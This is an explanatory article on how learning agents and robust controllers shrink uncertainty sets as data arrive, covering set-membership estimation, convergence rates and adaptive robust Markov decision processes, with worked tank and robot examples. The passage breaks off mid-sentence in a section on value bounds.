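# Shrinking uncertainty sets online as an agent gathers experience

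## What an uncertainty set is and why an agent would shrink it

An uncertainty set is the set of models, or of values for a model's unknown parameters, that an agent currently treats as possible. An agent is anything that observes an environment and acts on it, such as an autopilot, a warehouse robot or a reinforcement-learning program. Agents rarely know exactly how their environment will respond. For example, a delivery drone's controller may have the right equations of flight but not know the weight of today's parcel. It could act on the single most likely model, or it could keep every model it cannot yet rule out and choose actions that are acceptable under the worst of them. As the agent gathers data, it can rule out models and act less cautiously.

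Methods of this sort exist in both control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. In most of them, the agent repeatedly observes what its last action did, removes the models that the observation contradicts, plans for the worst remaining model, and acts.

An uncertainty set contains all the models that are plausible given the data, and its width reflects how much the agent has yet to learn. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the reinforcement-learning side, begins with the natural alternative of averaging the observed transitions and optimising for the average. The average alone doesn't show whether it came from ten observations or ten thousand.

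### A tank with one unknown number

Suppose the state of a system is a single number $x$, which changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t .$$

For example, $x$ could be the temperature of a tank above its surroundings, in convenient units, and $a$ the share of that warmth the tank keeps from one step to the next. The agent chooses the input $u$, which heats the tank if positive and cools it if negative. The disturbance $w$ is the part of the next state the model does not predict, and its magnitude never exceeds 0.1. The true value of $a$ is 0.5. The next state must not exceed 1, and the agent's goal is to heat the tank as much as possible within that limit.

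Suppose the tank is at $x = 1$ and the agent knows only that $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The worst case is $a = 1$ with $w = 0.1$, which gives a next state of $1.1 + u$. To keep that state at or below 1, the agent must cool the tank with $u \le -0.1$. For an agent that knows $a = 0.5$, the worst case is $0.6 + u$, so it may use any input up to 0.4. Both agents are safe, but the first gives up 0.5 units of input, its excess caution, because its set includes values of $a$ other than the true one.

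For a set whose upper end is $\bar a$, the largest safe input at $x = 1$ is $0.9 - \bar a$. The table lists this value for several sets.

| Uncertainty set for $a$ | Largest input the agent allows itself | Excess caution | Highest next state that can really occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0.8] | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| {0.5} | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
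| [0, 0.3], which excludes the truth | 0.6 | none, but the limit fails | 1.2 |

In *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) measure the size of a set by its diameter, the largest distance between any two members, and note that the diameter heavily influences how conservative a robust controller is. But at $x = 1$, the set [0, 0.5] has a diameter of 0.5 and does not make the agent's decision worse, because its upper end is the true value. False models left in the set matter only if they would change the decision.

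### The definitions in general form

Write $\Theta_t$ for the uncertainty set at step $t$, $\theta^*$ for the true model, and $J(\pi, \theta)$ for the performance of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) if $\theta$ were the true model. Count a policy that can break a safety limit under $\theta$ as having $J = -\infty$. A robust policy is then one that solves

$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta_t} J(\pi, \theta).$$

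Coverage means that the uncertainty set contains the true model, $\theta^* \in \Theta_t$. When coverage holds, the robust policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its real performance, because the minimum is taken over a set that includes the true model. If the set shrinks, the minimum is taken over fewer models, so the best lower bound the agent can guarantee never falls. In complicated problems, real performance can still fall for a while even as the guarantee improves.

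Excess caution at step $t$ is $\max_\pi J(\pi, \theta^*) - J(\pi_t, \theta^*)$, the gap between the best performance an agent could achieve if it knew the true model and the performance of the robust policy. It is zero when only the true model is left in the set. Regret is the total performance lost over the whole of learning, compared with a stated benchmark policy that knows the truth. An agent that found its tank at $x = 1$ a hundred times and never updated its set would accumulate a regret of 50 units of input. An agent that learns adds less regret per step each time it removes a harmful false model from its set, and learning methods are usually judged by how slowly their total regret grows.

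### Too wide and too narrow

An uncertainty set that is too large leads to what Li and colleagues call over-conservative control, while one that misses the true system may lead to unsafe behaviour. An overly large set also hinders a robot that learns by trial and error. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out that conservative bounds on model error shrink the region in which the robot may move freely, and so restrict the learning algorithm. The robot then collects poorer data, which keeps its bounds conservative.

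A set that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. In the last row of the table, the agent wrongly concludes that $a$ is at most 0.3. It computes the worst case as before, chooses $u = 0.6$, and overshoots the limit for every disturbance above −0.1. More data can correct a set that is too wide, but an agent that only ever removes models cannot recover the true model after discarding it. The true model is usually lost through misspecification, meaning that an assumption behind the set, such as the bound on the disturbance, is false. One outlier can be enough. Norton, in *Connections and Differences between Covariance-Based and Bound-Based Information Fusion*, calls the approach "vulnerable to mis-specified bounds" because the bounds apply to every sample.

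### What data can remove and what they cannot

The agent's uncertainty about $a$ is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. Each heating step reveals something about $a$, so the set may shrink.

Because of the disturbance $w$, even an agent that knows $a$ perfectly has to stop at $u = 0.4$, although it could otherwise go to 0.5. This margin of 0.1 is not excess caution, and more data will not remove it. The disturbance can also limit what the agent learns about $a$. Suppose $w$ happens to be zero at every step. An agent that always starts from $x = 1$ can then never tell $a = 0.5$ from $a = 0.55$ combined with a constant disturbance of −0.05. More generally, Tse, Dahleh and Tsitsiklis (1990) proved in *Optimal Asymptotic Identification Under Bounded Disturbances* that if the disturbance may take any values up to a bound $\delta$, no method can guarantee an eventual error smaller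 than $\delta$, however long the experiment runs. More optimistic results assume that the disturbance is random and occasionally comes close to its bounds.

The system may also change later, which is called nonstationarity. Someone may fit a lid on the tank next month, so that it keeps 70 per cent of its warmth. If an agent has shrunk its set to {0.5} and applies $u = 0.4$, the tank could then reach 1.2. The agent's past data were all correct, but they were collected before the lid was fitted. To protect against such changes, a designer needs to keep a margin however well the agent knows the current system.

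Only missing knowledge justifies shrinking the set, but all three concerns can be written as the same set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) considers an environment that may be partly unknown "or even time-varying", and covers both possibilities with one set, which contains every model within a fixed distance (the robustness budget) of a nominal model. An interval such as [0, 1] for the tank could likewise mean "the agent has not measured $a$" or "$a$ may move anywhere in this range". The agent cannot tell from the data which of these the designer meant. If it mistakes the second for the first, it will shrink the interval as it learns and lose protection it was supposed to keep.

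### Safety at every step, and not only in the limit

An agent that trusts its best estimate can be unsafe while it is learning, even if it eventually becomes safe. Suppose its estimates of $a$ are 0.2, 0.7 and then 0.5 at every later step. Learning has succeeded, but at the first step the agent believed it could use $u = 0.7$, and the tank could have reached 1.3.

With uncertainty sets, the safety argument holds even before the agent has finished learning. At step $t$ the agent picks an action that is safe for every model in $\Theta_t$, so the action is safe in reality if the true model is in $\Theta_t$. The set does not have to be small, so the guarantee holds from the first step, when the agent knows almost nothing. The first four rows of the table trace such a history, and the real next state stays within the limit in each row.

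It also helps if the sets are nested, each lying inside the one before. The sets then cover the truth at every step as long as the agent never removes it. A plan that was safe for every model in the previous set is also safe for every model in the new one, so an update never invalidates a plan the agent was relying on. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) uses nested sets that cover the truth, keeping exactly the parameters that explain all previous observations. It obtains safety with probability 1, provided its prior assumptions hold, including the disturbance bound. Sets that come from statistical estimates usually cover the truth only with some chosen high probability, so the safety guarantee holds only with that probability.

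### Planning ahead: model predictive control and Markov decision processes

The tank example looks only one step ahead, which is often not enough. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a state can satisfy every constraint and still make a later violation unavoidable, like a car that has not yet hit the wall but can no longer brake in time. Control engineers commonly handle this with model predictive control (MPC). At each step the controller computes a sequence of inputs over a finite horizon, applies only the first, measures the new state and solves the problem again. The plan has to end in a region where some simple controller is already known to be safe. In the robust version, the constraints must hold for all models in the uncertainty set and all disturbances within the bound. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff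 and colleagues, 2021) explains that a wide set forces tight constraints, which take priority over the task, so performance is usually poor. Robust adaptive MPC keeps the same design but replaces the initial set $\Theta_0$ with the updated set $\Theta_t$. Its designers also need recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

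A Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. A policy's return is the sum of its expected rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set. This kind of uncertainty set is called an ambiguity set because its members are probability distributions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the model to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and defines a policy's robust return as its lowest expected return over the set. For example, a robot might slip on some fraction of its steps and know only that the fraction lies between 0.1 and 0.5. At first it plans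 as if it slipped on half its steps. Even if data narrows the range to exactly 0.2, the robot will still slip on one step in five. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such a decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", meaning that it averages over chance and takes the worst case only over what it does not know. The tank's controller takes the worst case over both.

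### Where the idea came from

Engineers worked with such sets well before they used them for learning. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, considered the case where only bounds on the measurement errors and inputs are known, and concluded that the estimate of a system's state should be a set rather than a single vector. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credit Witsenhausen with the approach and Schweppe with the method of enclosing the possible states in an ellipsoid, which takes little computation to update.

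Bertsekas and Rhodes's second paper that year, *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971), moved from estimation to control. It lets "Nature" choose the disturbances as an adversary would, and works backwards from the last step. It finds the states from which some input leads into the target whatever Nature does, then the earlier states from which some input leads safely into those, and so on. These sets of states form a tube through time. The controller can guarantee keeping to the limits until the last step if the state is inside the tube; otherwise Nature can force a violation by then. Bertsekas and Rhodes used sets to describe disturbances and unknown states, and took the system's equations as given. Fogel and Huang (1982) applied bounded errors to a model's unknown parameters, again using ellipsoids, and by 1990 Tse and colleagues were using the term "uncertainty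 set" for all the systems consistent with the data so far.

Adaptive control developed alongside this work, mostly without sets. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace it to the autopilots of the 1950s, which had to adjust themselves to widely varying flight conditions. By the 1980s theorists could prove that such controllers were stable and would meet their goals in the limit. In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics could make the standard adaptation rules fail. Researchers responded with robust adaptive control, in which they modified the rules or required command signals varied enough to keep the parameter estimates from drifting.

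Since about 2010 the two lines have largely merged into learning-based control, which uses data to shrink the set that a robust controller has to guard against. The field has grown quickly, and Schoellig and colleagues count 182 papers in its sessions at the main control conference since 2016. Fogel and Huang bounded a short list of parameters, but many recent methods bound an entire unknown function, such as the force of the air on a drone at each height above the ground.

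## Cutting away the models that the data rule out

Set-membership estimation keeps exactly the parameters that could have produced the data under the assumed disturbance bound. In the tank example, the agent knows which input it applied, so it can subtract that input from the next state. At $x = 1$, this leaves $y = a + w$. Since $w$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, $a$ must lie within 0.1 of $y$.

The agent starts with the set [0, 1] and applies the largest input it allows itself, −0.1. The next state is 0.45, so $y = 0.55$ and $a$ lies in [0.45, 0.65]. This interval becomes the new set, and the input limit rises from −0.1 to 0.25. The next time the tank is at $x = 1$ (ignoring anything the agent learns in between), it applies 0.25 and measures 0.67. Now $y = 0.42$, which puts $a$ in [0.32, 0.52]. Only the values in [0.45, 0.52] fit both observations. The input limit is now $0.9 - 0.52 = 0.38$,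 and excess caution has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02.

Either observation alone would leave an interval 0.2 wide, but together they leave one 0.07 wide because the two disturbances happened to have opposite signs (+0.05 and −0.08). An observation at state $x$ gives an interval of width $0.2/|x|$, so at $x = 0.1$ the interval is 2 units wide, and at $x = 0$ the agent learns nothing about $a$. The data have to keep varying in ways that provide information about every parameter, a condition called persistent excitation.

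### The update, and why it keeps the truth

In general form, the system is $x_{t+1} = \theta^* z_t + w_t$, where $z_t$ lists the current state and input, $\theta^*$ holds the true parameters, and $W$ is the set of disturbances that the designer assumes possible. Each observation defines the parameters consistent with it, and the agent intersects them with its old set:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \{\theta : x_{t+1} - \theta z_t \in W\}, \qquad \Theta_{t+1} = \Theta_t \cap \Delta_{t+1}.$$

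The two properties that the safety argument needs take one line each:

- The sets are nested, because an intersection with $\Theta_t$ contains nothing outside $\Theta_t$.
- They keep the truth, because $x_{t+1} - \theta^* z_t = w_t \in W$ puts $\theta^*$ in every $\Delta_{t+1}$, so if $\theta^*$ was in $\Theta_0$ it is in every later set.

The proof assumes only that the initial set contains the true parameter and that the disturbance bound holds at every step. The disturbances may be random, periodic or chosen by an adversary. Li and colleagues point out that randomness matters only for proving how fast the set shrinks. Without further assumptions, the agent can't discard any more parameters, because each one left in the set could have produced the same data under some permitted sequence of disturbances.

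### Keeping the set simple enough to compute

With one unknown number, the set is always an interval, and the agent only has to store its two ends. Suppose the heater's efficiency $b$ is also unknown, so the model is $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$. Each observation now confines the pair $(a, b)$ to a strip between two parallel lines, whose slope depends on the current state and input. The intersection of many strips is a polygon, and new strips can keep adding sides to it. With more unknowns, it becomes a polytope, the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. For an aircraft model with four state variables, every step adds eight inequalities, or 8,000 after a thousand steps. A controller that has to respect the whole set would therefore take longer to compute each step as observations accumulated.

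*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2020) avoids this by fixing the directions of the polytope's faces in advance. The set has the form $\{\theta : M\theta \le \mu_t\}$, where the matrix $M$ is fixed and only the offsets $\mu_t$ change. The simplest choice of $M$ gives a box. At each update, the algorithm finds the smallest set of this shape that contains every parameter in the old set consistent with the last $N_u$ observations. It solves one linear program (the optimisation of a linear expression under linear inequalities) for each face, which in effect pushes that face inwards until it touches a surviving parameter. Because the number of faces and $N_u$ are both fixed, the work per update stays constant.

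The old set already has the permitted shape, so the new one always fits inside it. The new set also contains the exact intersection. The approximation therefore preserves both nesting and coverage, but the agent keeps some models that the data have already ruled out.

The tank with two unknowns shows why it helps to use a window of several observations. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both start in [0, 1], both are really 0.5, and the agent runs a test in which the temperature limit does not apply. From $x = 1$ it tries $u = 1$ and measures a next state of 1, so $a + b$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip runs diagonally between opposite corners of the square, so the smallest box around it is still the whole square. From $x = 1$ with $u = -1$ the agent measures 0, so $a - b$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the smallest box around this strip is also the whole square. An agent that fitted a box after each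 observation would therefore learn nothing. If it intersects both strips before fitting the box, it learns that $a$ and $b$ each lie in [0.4, 0.6]. The exact set is a diamond with half the area of that box.

In a simulation by Lu and colleagues with three unknown parameters, the box shrank to about 18 per cent of its initial size after 100 steps. The designer can choose more face directions for a closer fit, but each update then requires solving more linear programs.

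### Why extreme disturbances are informative

If the agent observes its tank $T$ times at $x = 1$, the exact set runs from $0.4 + w_{\text{high}}$ to $0.6 + w_{\text{low}}$, where $w_{\text{high}}$ and $w_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest disturbances so far. The other observations are redundant. A disturbance close to −0.1 brings the upper end down almost to the true value of 0.5, because only a value of $a$ near 0.5 or below could have produced such a low reading. If the disturbance were always either +0.1 or −0.1, the agent would know $a$ exactly once it had seen one of each.

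If the disturbance is uniformly distributed between its bounds, the average width of the set is $0.4/(T+1)$. The usual alternative is least squares, which picks the parameters that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors and puts a confidence region around them. In this example the least-squares estimate is the average of the $y$ values, and its error falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The table compares the two methods, assuming in least squares' favor that the disturbance's standard deviation is known.

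| Observations at $x = 1$ | Average width of the membership set | Width of a 95% least-squares interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.00040 | 0.0072 |

The least-squares interval misses the truth in about one run in twenty. The membership set never misses it as long as the bound holds.

### The rate for dynamical systems

This calculation is easy because every observation starts from the same state. Most of the earlier theory made a similar simplification, covering regression problems in which the inputs were fixed in advance. Bai, Cho and Tempo proved in 1998 that the exact set then shrinks to the truth with probability 1. In a dynamical system, each disturbance affects the next state, so the data are not independent of the disturbances. Lu and colleagues proved convergence for such systems, provided the data always vary enough. In 2024 Li and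 colleagues gave the first finite-time rate, meaning a bound on the size of the set after a given number of steps.

Their result rests on three assumptions:

- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, and every coordinate stays within $\pm w_{\max}$.
- States and inputs stay bounded and have some randomness in every direction, whatever happened before. A controller can arrange this by adding a little noise to its inputs.
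- The bound is tight. In every coordinate, the disturbance comes within $\epsilon$ of $+w_{\max}$, and likewise of $-w_{\max}$, with a probability of at least $q_w(\epsilon) > 0$, however small $\epsilon$ is.

Suppose a wrong model differs from the truth by $\gamma$. It survives step $t$ only if every coordinate of $w_t - \gamma z_t$ still lies within the bound. When $\gamma z_t$ is large, a disturbance close to the right edge will push the difference over it and eliminate the model. The proof cuts the $T$ steps into blocks of length $m$, long enough that with high probability each block contains a step at which $\gamma z_t$ is large. Which step this is depends on earlier disturbances. But the disturbance at that step is a fresh draw, independent of everything before it, so the model has a new chance of being caught in every block. For a wrong model at distance of order $d$ from the truth,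 the probability of surviving all the blocks is at most

$$\left(1 - q_w\!\left(\frac{c\,d}{\sqrt{n_x}}\right)\right)^{T/m},$$

where $n_x$ is the number of state variables and $c$ a constant. For uniform and truncated Gaussian disturbances (a bell curve cut off at the bound), $q_w(\epsilon)$ is at least proportional to $\epsilon$. The survival probability then falls roughly like $e^{-\text{const}\cdot dT/m}$, so after $T$ steps only models within a distance of about $1/T$ are likely to remain, up to logarithmic factors.

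A single wrong model is not enough, because the proof has to exclude all of them at once. It does this by covering the possible directions of error with a finite grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. With $n_u$ inputs, the final bound on the diameter is of order

$$\frac{n_x^{1.5}(n_x + n_u)^2}{T},$$

compared with $\sqrt{n_x + n_u}/\sqrt{T}$ for least squares. For four state variables and two inputs, the dimension factors are 288 and about 2.4. Taken literally, the better rate would pay off only after more than ten thousand steps. Li and colleagues think the poor dependence on dimension is probably an artefact of the proof. They simulated systems with 5 to 25 state variables, and the membership sets did not scale much worse than the least-squares regions.

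The boxes and other fixed-direction polytopes also shrink to the truth with probability 1, but Lu and colleagues could only prove a weaker bound for them. One well-placed disturbance is enough to cut a wrong model out of the exact set, but the proof for fixed directions requires all $N_u$ disturbances in a window to land near particular points of the boundary. If each does so with probability 0.1, a window of two meets the condition only 1% of the time. For the tank with two unknowns, this argument gives a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the proved advantage over least squares disappears. The boxes may well shrink faster than this rate.

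### Least squares and the Boeing 747

Zeng, Yu and Ozay (2025) showed in *System Identification Under Bounded Noise* that a better analysis of least squares can't close the gap, at least for systems with a single state variable, because least squares converges at only $1/\sqrt{T}$ even when the noise is bounded. They also proved that no method can beat $1/T$ for stable linear systems if the noise does not concentrate at its bounds, so the rate of set membership is already optimal in the number of samples.

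The difference comes from how quickly the data can distinguish two similar systems whose parameters differ by $\epsilon$. Under Gaussian noise, the evidence separating them after $T$ steps grows like $T\epsilon^2$, so telling them apart takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. Under bounded noise it can grow like $T\epsilon$, because a disturbance near its bound sometimes produces a state that is possible under one system and impossible under the other. Least squares adds the squared error from such an observation to its sum like any other, even though that observation alone rules out one of the systems.

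The two methods also combine well. Zeng and colleagues moved the least-squares estimate to the nearest point of the membership set whenever it fell outside. In another version, they minimised the squared errors within the membership set only. In simulations of a system with four state variables, both hybrids had the low error of least squares when data were scarce and the faster convergence of set membership later on.

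Li and colleagues tested the sets themselves on a linearised model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed dynamics, with four state variables, two inputs and 24 unknown parameters. They applied random inputs, drew disturbances between −2 and 2 from either a uniform or a truncated Gaussian distribution, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The membership set was smaller than the 90 per cent confidence region of least squares and shrank faster. But they computed that region from general-purpose inequalities, which tend to have conservative constants, so part of the difference in size may come from the formulas rather than from least squares itself. The difference in rate is better supported because it agrees with the proofs.

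### When the bound is infinite, too loose or unknown

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the only valid $W$ is the whole space. Every parameter is then consistent with every observation, and the set never shrinks. Cutting the noise off at three standard deviations eventually fails, because about one disturbance in 370 exceeds that bound, and a single one removes the true parameter from the set. For unbounded noise, Li and colleagues recommend the confidence regions of least squares. A later paper, *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026), develops a variant of set membership that does converge under unbounded random noise. Its sets are proved to shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in the number $N$ of observations, which is a slower rate than the one proved for bounded noise.

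A finite bound is also often looser than necessary, because engineers usually find it easier to overestimate a disturbance than to know its exact range. Suppose the tank's designer assumes a bound of 0.15 when the disturbance never exceeds 0.1. However many observations the agent collects at $x = 1$, the set shrinks only to [0.45, 0.55]. The controller also plans for a disturbance of 0.15, so its input limit settles at $1 - 0.55 - 0.15 = 0.3$ when 0.4 would be safe. Half of this 0.1 difference comes from the remaining width of the set, and half comes from overestimating the disturbance.

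Li and colleagues show that, in general, the set converges as fast as before, but to a neighbourhood of the truth whose size is at most proportional to the overestimate. Lu and colleagues obtain a similar result and show that the guaranteed maximum size of this neighbourhood is smaller when the data vary more strongly. More data of the same kind do not reduce that maximum to zero. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) states that convergence requires the tight bound. A loose bound still preserves coverage.

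An agent can try to learn the bound along with the parameters. A natural estimate is the smallest bound under which at least one model still explains all the data:

$$\bar w_T = \min_\theta \max_{t<T} \|x_{t+1} - \theta z_t\|_\infty .$$

For the tank's two observations, 0.55 and 0.42, the best-fitting value is $a = 0.485$. It misses both by 0.065, so $\bar w = 0.065$. If the agent used this as its bound, the set would shrink to {0.485} and exclude the true 0.5. The estimate converges to the real bound as data accumulate, but it can never exceed that bound, so any error makes the set too small and can exclude the true value.

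UCB-SME (for "upper confidence bound") by Li and colleagues corrects for this by using $\bar w_T + \delta_T$ as the bound, where the margin $\delta_T$ shrinks over time. In the tank example, a margin of 0.015 would be enough to bring 0.5 back into the set. With a suitable margin, the set contains the truth with high probability and its diameter still falls like $1/T$, with an additional factor of $\sqrt{n_x}$. The guarantee is now probabilistic, and the sets may no longer be nested because the agent recomputes the bound at every step.

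Choosing the margin is the hard part in practice, because the theoretical formula depends on how often the disturbance comes near its edges and how strongly the data vary, which a designer will rarely know. In the Boeing simulation, Li and colleagues kept the formula's dependence on time and dimension but set its constant to 0.01 by hand. UCB-SME then behaved almost entirely as the theory predicts and beat the least-squares region. The runs with bounds 2, 3, 5 and 10 times too large also matched the theorem on loose bounds. But the proof of coverage does not apply to a hand-tuned margin, and a good result in one simulation is weaker support than a proof.

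### Other disturbance shapes and nonlinear systems

The rate above assumes that the disturbance fills a box with equal sides. Real disturbances are often lopsided. Wind and solar output, for example, fluctuates more where more capacity is installed. Drawing a larger box around the true range gives a loose bound, so the uncertainty set may stop shrinking too early. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) therefore extends the analysis to any convex disturbance set.

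Xu and Li's main step was to weaken the tightness assumption. Lu and colleagues used an older version, which requires disturbances close to every point of the boundary. For a uniform disturbance with $n$ coordinates, this gives a rate of only $T^{-1/n}$, or $T^{-1/4}$ for the aircraft. Xu and Li require only that the disturbance sometimes falls into a thin slice along each face in some group of faces that together enclose the set. A slice of thickness $\epsilon$ along a flat face has a volume proportional to $\epsilon$, which restores the $1/T$ rate for uniform and truncated Gaussian disturbances on any polytope.

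A ball has no flat faces, so a thin slice off it is a small cap whose volume shrinks much faster than its thickness. The proved rate for a uniform disturbance on a ball is $T^{-2/(n+1)}$. For four coordinates this is $T^{-0.4}$, which is slower than the rate for least squares. But in a second simulation of the Boeing 747, the sets for a ball were only slightly worse than those for a polytope, so the bound is probably pessimistic.

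Set membership also works for many nonlinear systems, provided that the unknown parameters enter linearly. In a pendulum, for instance, the known function $\sin(\alpha)$ of the angle $\alpha$ is multiplied by an unknown constant that depends on the rod's length. The strips and intersections are the same as before, with the known functions in place of $z_t$. *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the $1/T$ rate carries over under random inputs if these functions are real-analytic, which includes polynomials, sines and cosines. A real-analytic function cannot be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere, so random movement around any state gives some information about its coefficient. A function with flat pieces can be zero throughout the region where the system happens to stay, in which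 case the data give no information about its coefficient.

In simulations of a pendulum and of a quadrotor with seven unknown parameters, Musavi and colleagues found that the diameters fell like $1/T$. Their theorem proves that the constants in the rate exist but doesn't give their values, so a designer could not use it to calculate how long to collect data. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (Yi, Lu and Yu, 2026) later showed how the rate depends on dimension for bilinear systems, a class of nonlinear systems in which the input multiplies the state, as when opening a valve changes how fast a tank loses heat. With $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, the number of samples needed for a diameter of $\epsilon$ grows at most like $n^{3.5}m^5/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The dimension factor is already 4,096 for four state variables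 and two inputs, so this bound is also more useful for showing how the number of samples depends on $\epsilon$ than for predicting how much data an agent needs.

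## Contracting the ambiguity set of a robust Markov decision process

Set-membership estimation can discard a model after one reading because the disturbance has a hard limit. This is rarely possible with transition probabilities. The slipping robot, for example, has a slip rate somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. At every rate in that range, the robot might or might not slip on a given step, so no single observation rules out any of the models. Data only make some models less probable than others. The agent therefore needs a rule for deciding when a model is improbable enough to leave out of its planning.

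### The robust Bellman equation with a changing set

To plan in a Markov decision process, an agent computes the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward it can expect from there. Write $U^t_{s,a}$ for the ambiguity set at time $t$, containing the next-state distributions that the agent still considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust values solve the equation

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in U^t_{s,a}} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_t(s') \Big],$$

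where $r$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For each action the agent assumes the worst distribution in the set, and it picks the action whose worst case is best. To find $V_t$, it can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so all guesses converge to the same solution.

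The equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is exact only if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that any distribution from one local set can occur together with any distribution from another. Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge and come back in a steady wind of unknown direction. Each crossing succeeds with probability 0.5 against the wind and 0.9 with it, so the round trip succeeds with probability 0.45 whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set also contains the impossible case of a headwind both ways, so the robot plans for a success probability of 0.25. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess player who prepares for the worst in every position separately, although some of those positions could never occur in the same game.

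The set stays fixed while the agent solves the equation. If the agent then shrinks the set and solves again, no state's robust value can fall as long as the rewards stay the same. Each round is an ordinary robust planning problem, so the convergence argument still applies. But the agent plans as if the current set were permanent, so it gives an action no credit for information that would shrink the set later.

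### A finite list of candidate models

Choi and Li (2025) turn this into a complete algorithm in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*. They apply it to an uncrewed aircraft that surveys a network of locations, each with an unknown type of threat. The possible types are a short list of "prototypes", each a full model of how the threat behaves. The true type has to be on the list because Bayes' rule assigns probability only to the listed models.

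The algorithm works as follows:

1. Each location starts with the full list as its set and an equal belief $b_0(\theta)$ in every prototype $\theta$.
2. Every $K$ steps, the agent solves the robust Bellman equation with the current sets and follows the resulting policy.
3. When it takes a sensing action $a$ at a location and observes $o$, it updates its belief there by Bayes' rule: $b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, p(o \mid a, \theta)$.
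4. If the belief in one prototype reaches a threshold $\rho_{\text{lock}}$, the agent commits to it and drops all the others. Otherwise it removes every prototype whose belief is below a small threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{prune}}$.

For example, suppose the slipping robot has two candidate slip rates, 0.1 and 0.5, and a commitment threshold of 0.95. Each step without a slip multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and each slip divides them by 5. After six steps without a slip, the odds are 34 to 1, which gives a belief of 0.97 in the rate 0.1, so the robot commits to it.

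Choi and Li compared their adaptive planner with a static robust planner, which always keeps the full list, and a nominal planner, which always plans for the prototype currently estimated to be most probable. The table gives averages over 100 runs on a grid of 12 locations with three prototypes. An "exposure" is one detection of the aircraft by the threat.

| Simulation | Planner | Observation reward | Exposures | Total reward |
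|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian observations, 2,000 steps | Adaptive | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| | Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| | Static robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Non-Gaussian observations, 3,000 steps | Adaptive | 7,335 | 77 | 4,417 |
| | Nominal | 8,415 | 109 | −154 |
| | Static robust | 3,210 | 88 | −1,998 |

The nominal planner gathered the most information but lost many points to early mistakes, since each exposure immediately subtracted 50 points in the first simulation and 10 in the second. Despite its caution, the static robust planner had more exposures than the adaptive one. In the first simulation, it always used the sensing mode that is tolerable against every type of threat. Each type also has a mode that brings more reward at less risk, but choosing that mode requires knowing the type. The adaptive planner had about as many exposures as the static one for the first 500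 steps, while its sets were still shrinking, and fewer afterwards. Excess caution therefore reduced both safety and reward here, though that result depends on how Choi and Li designed the threats.

The adaptive planner also had the highest average total in a third set of simulations, on networks of 9 to 40 locations. The number of steps it needed to narrow every set to one prototype grew roughly in proportion to the number of locations, up to about 5,200. Shrinking the sets also saves computation, because each minimum is taken over fewer models. In the first simulation, the adaptive planner took 32 milliseconds per step and the static one took 47.

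In all these simulations, the aircraft's transition probabilities were the same under every prototype, and only the rewards were uncertain. The theory also covers uncertain transitions, which are the harder case, but the experiments don't test them.

### How far apart the robust and nominal values can be

Choi and Li prove a bound on the gap between the robust value $V_r$ and the nominal value $V_n$, which the agent gets by planning for a single model in the set. Let $\Delta_r$ be the largest difference in reward between that model and any other in the set. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest difference in their transition probabilities, summed over next states, and let $M$ be the largest possible value, which is the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Then in every state

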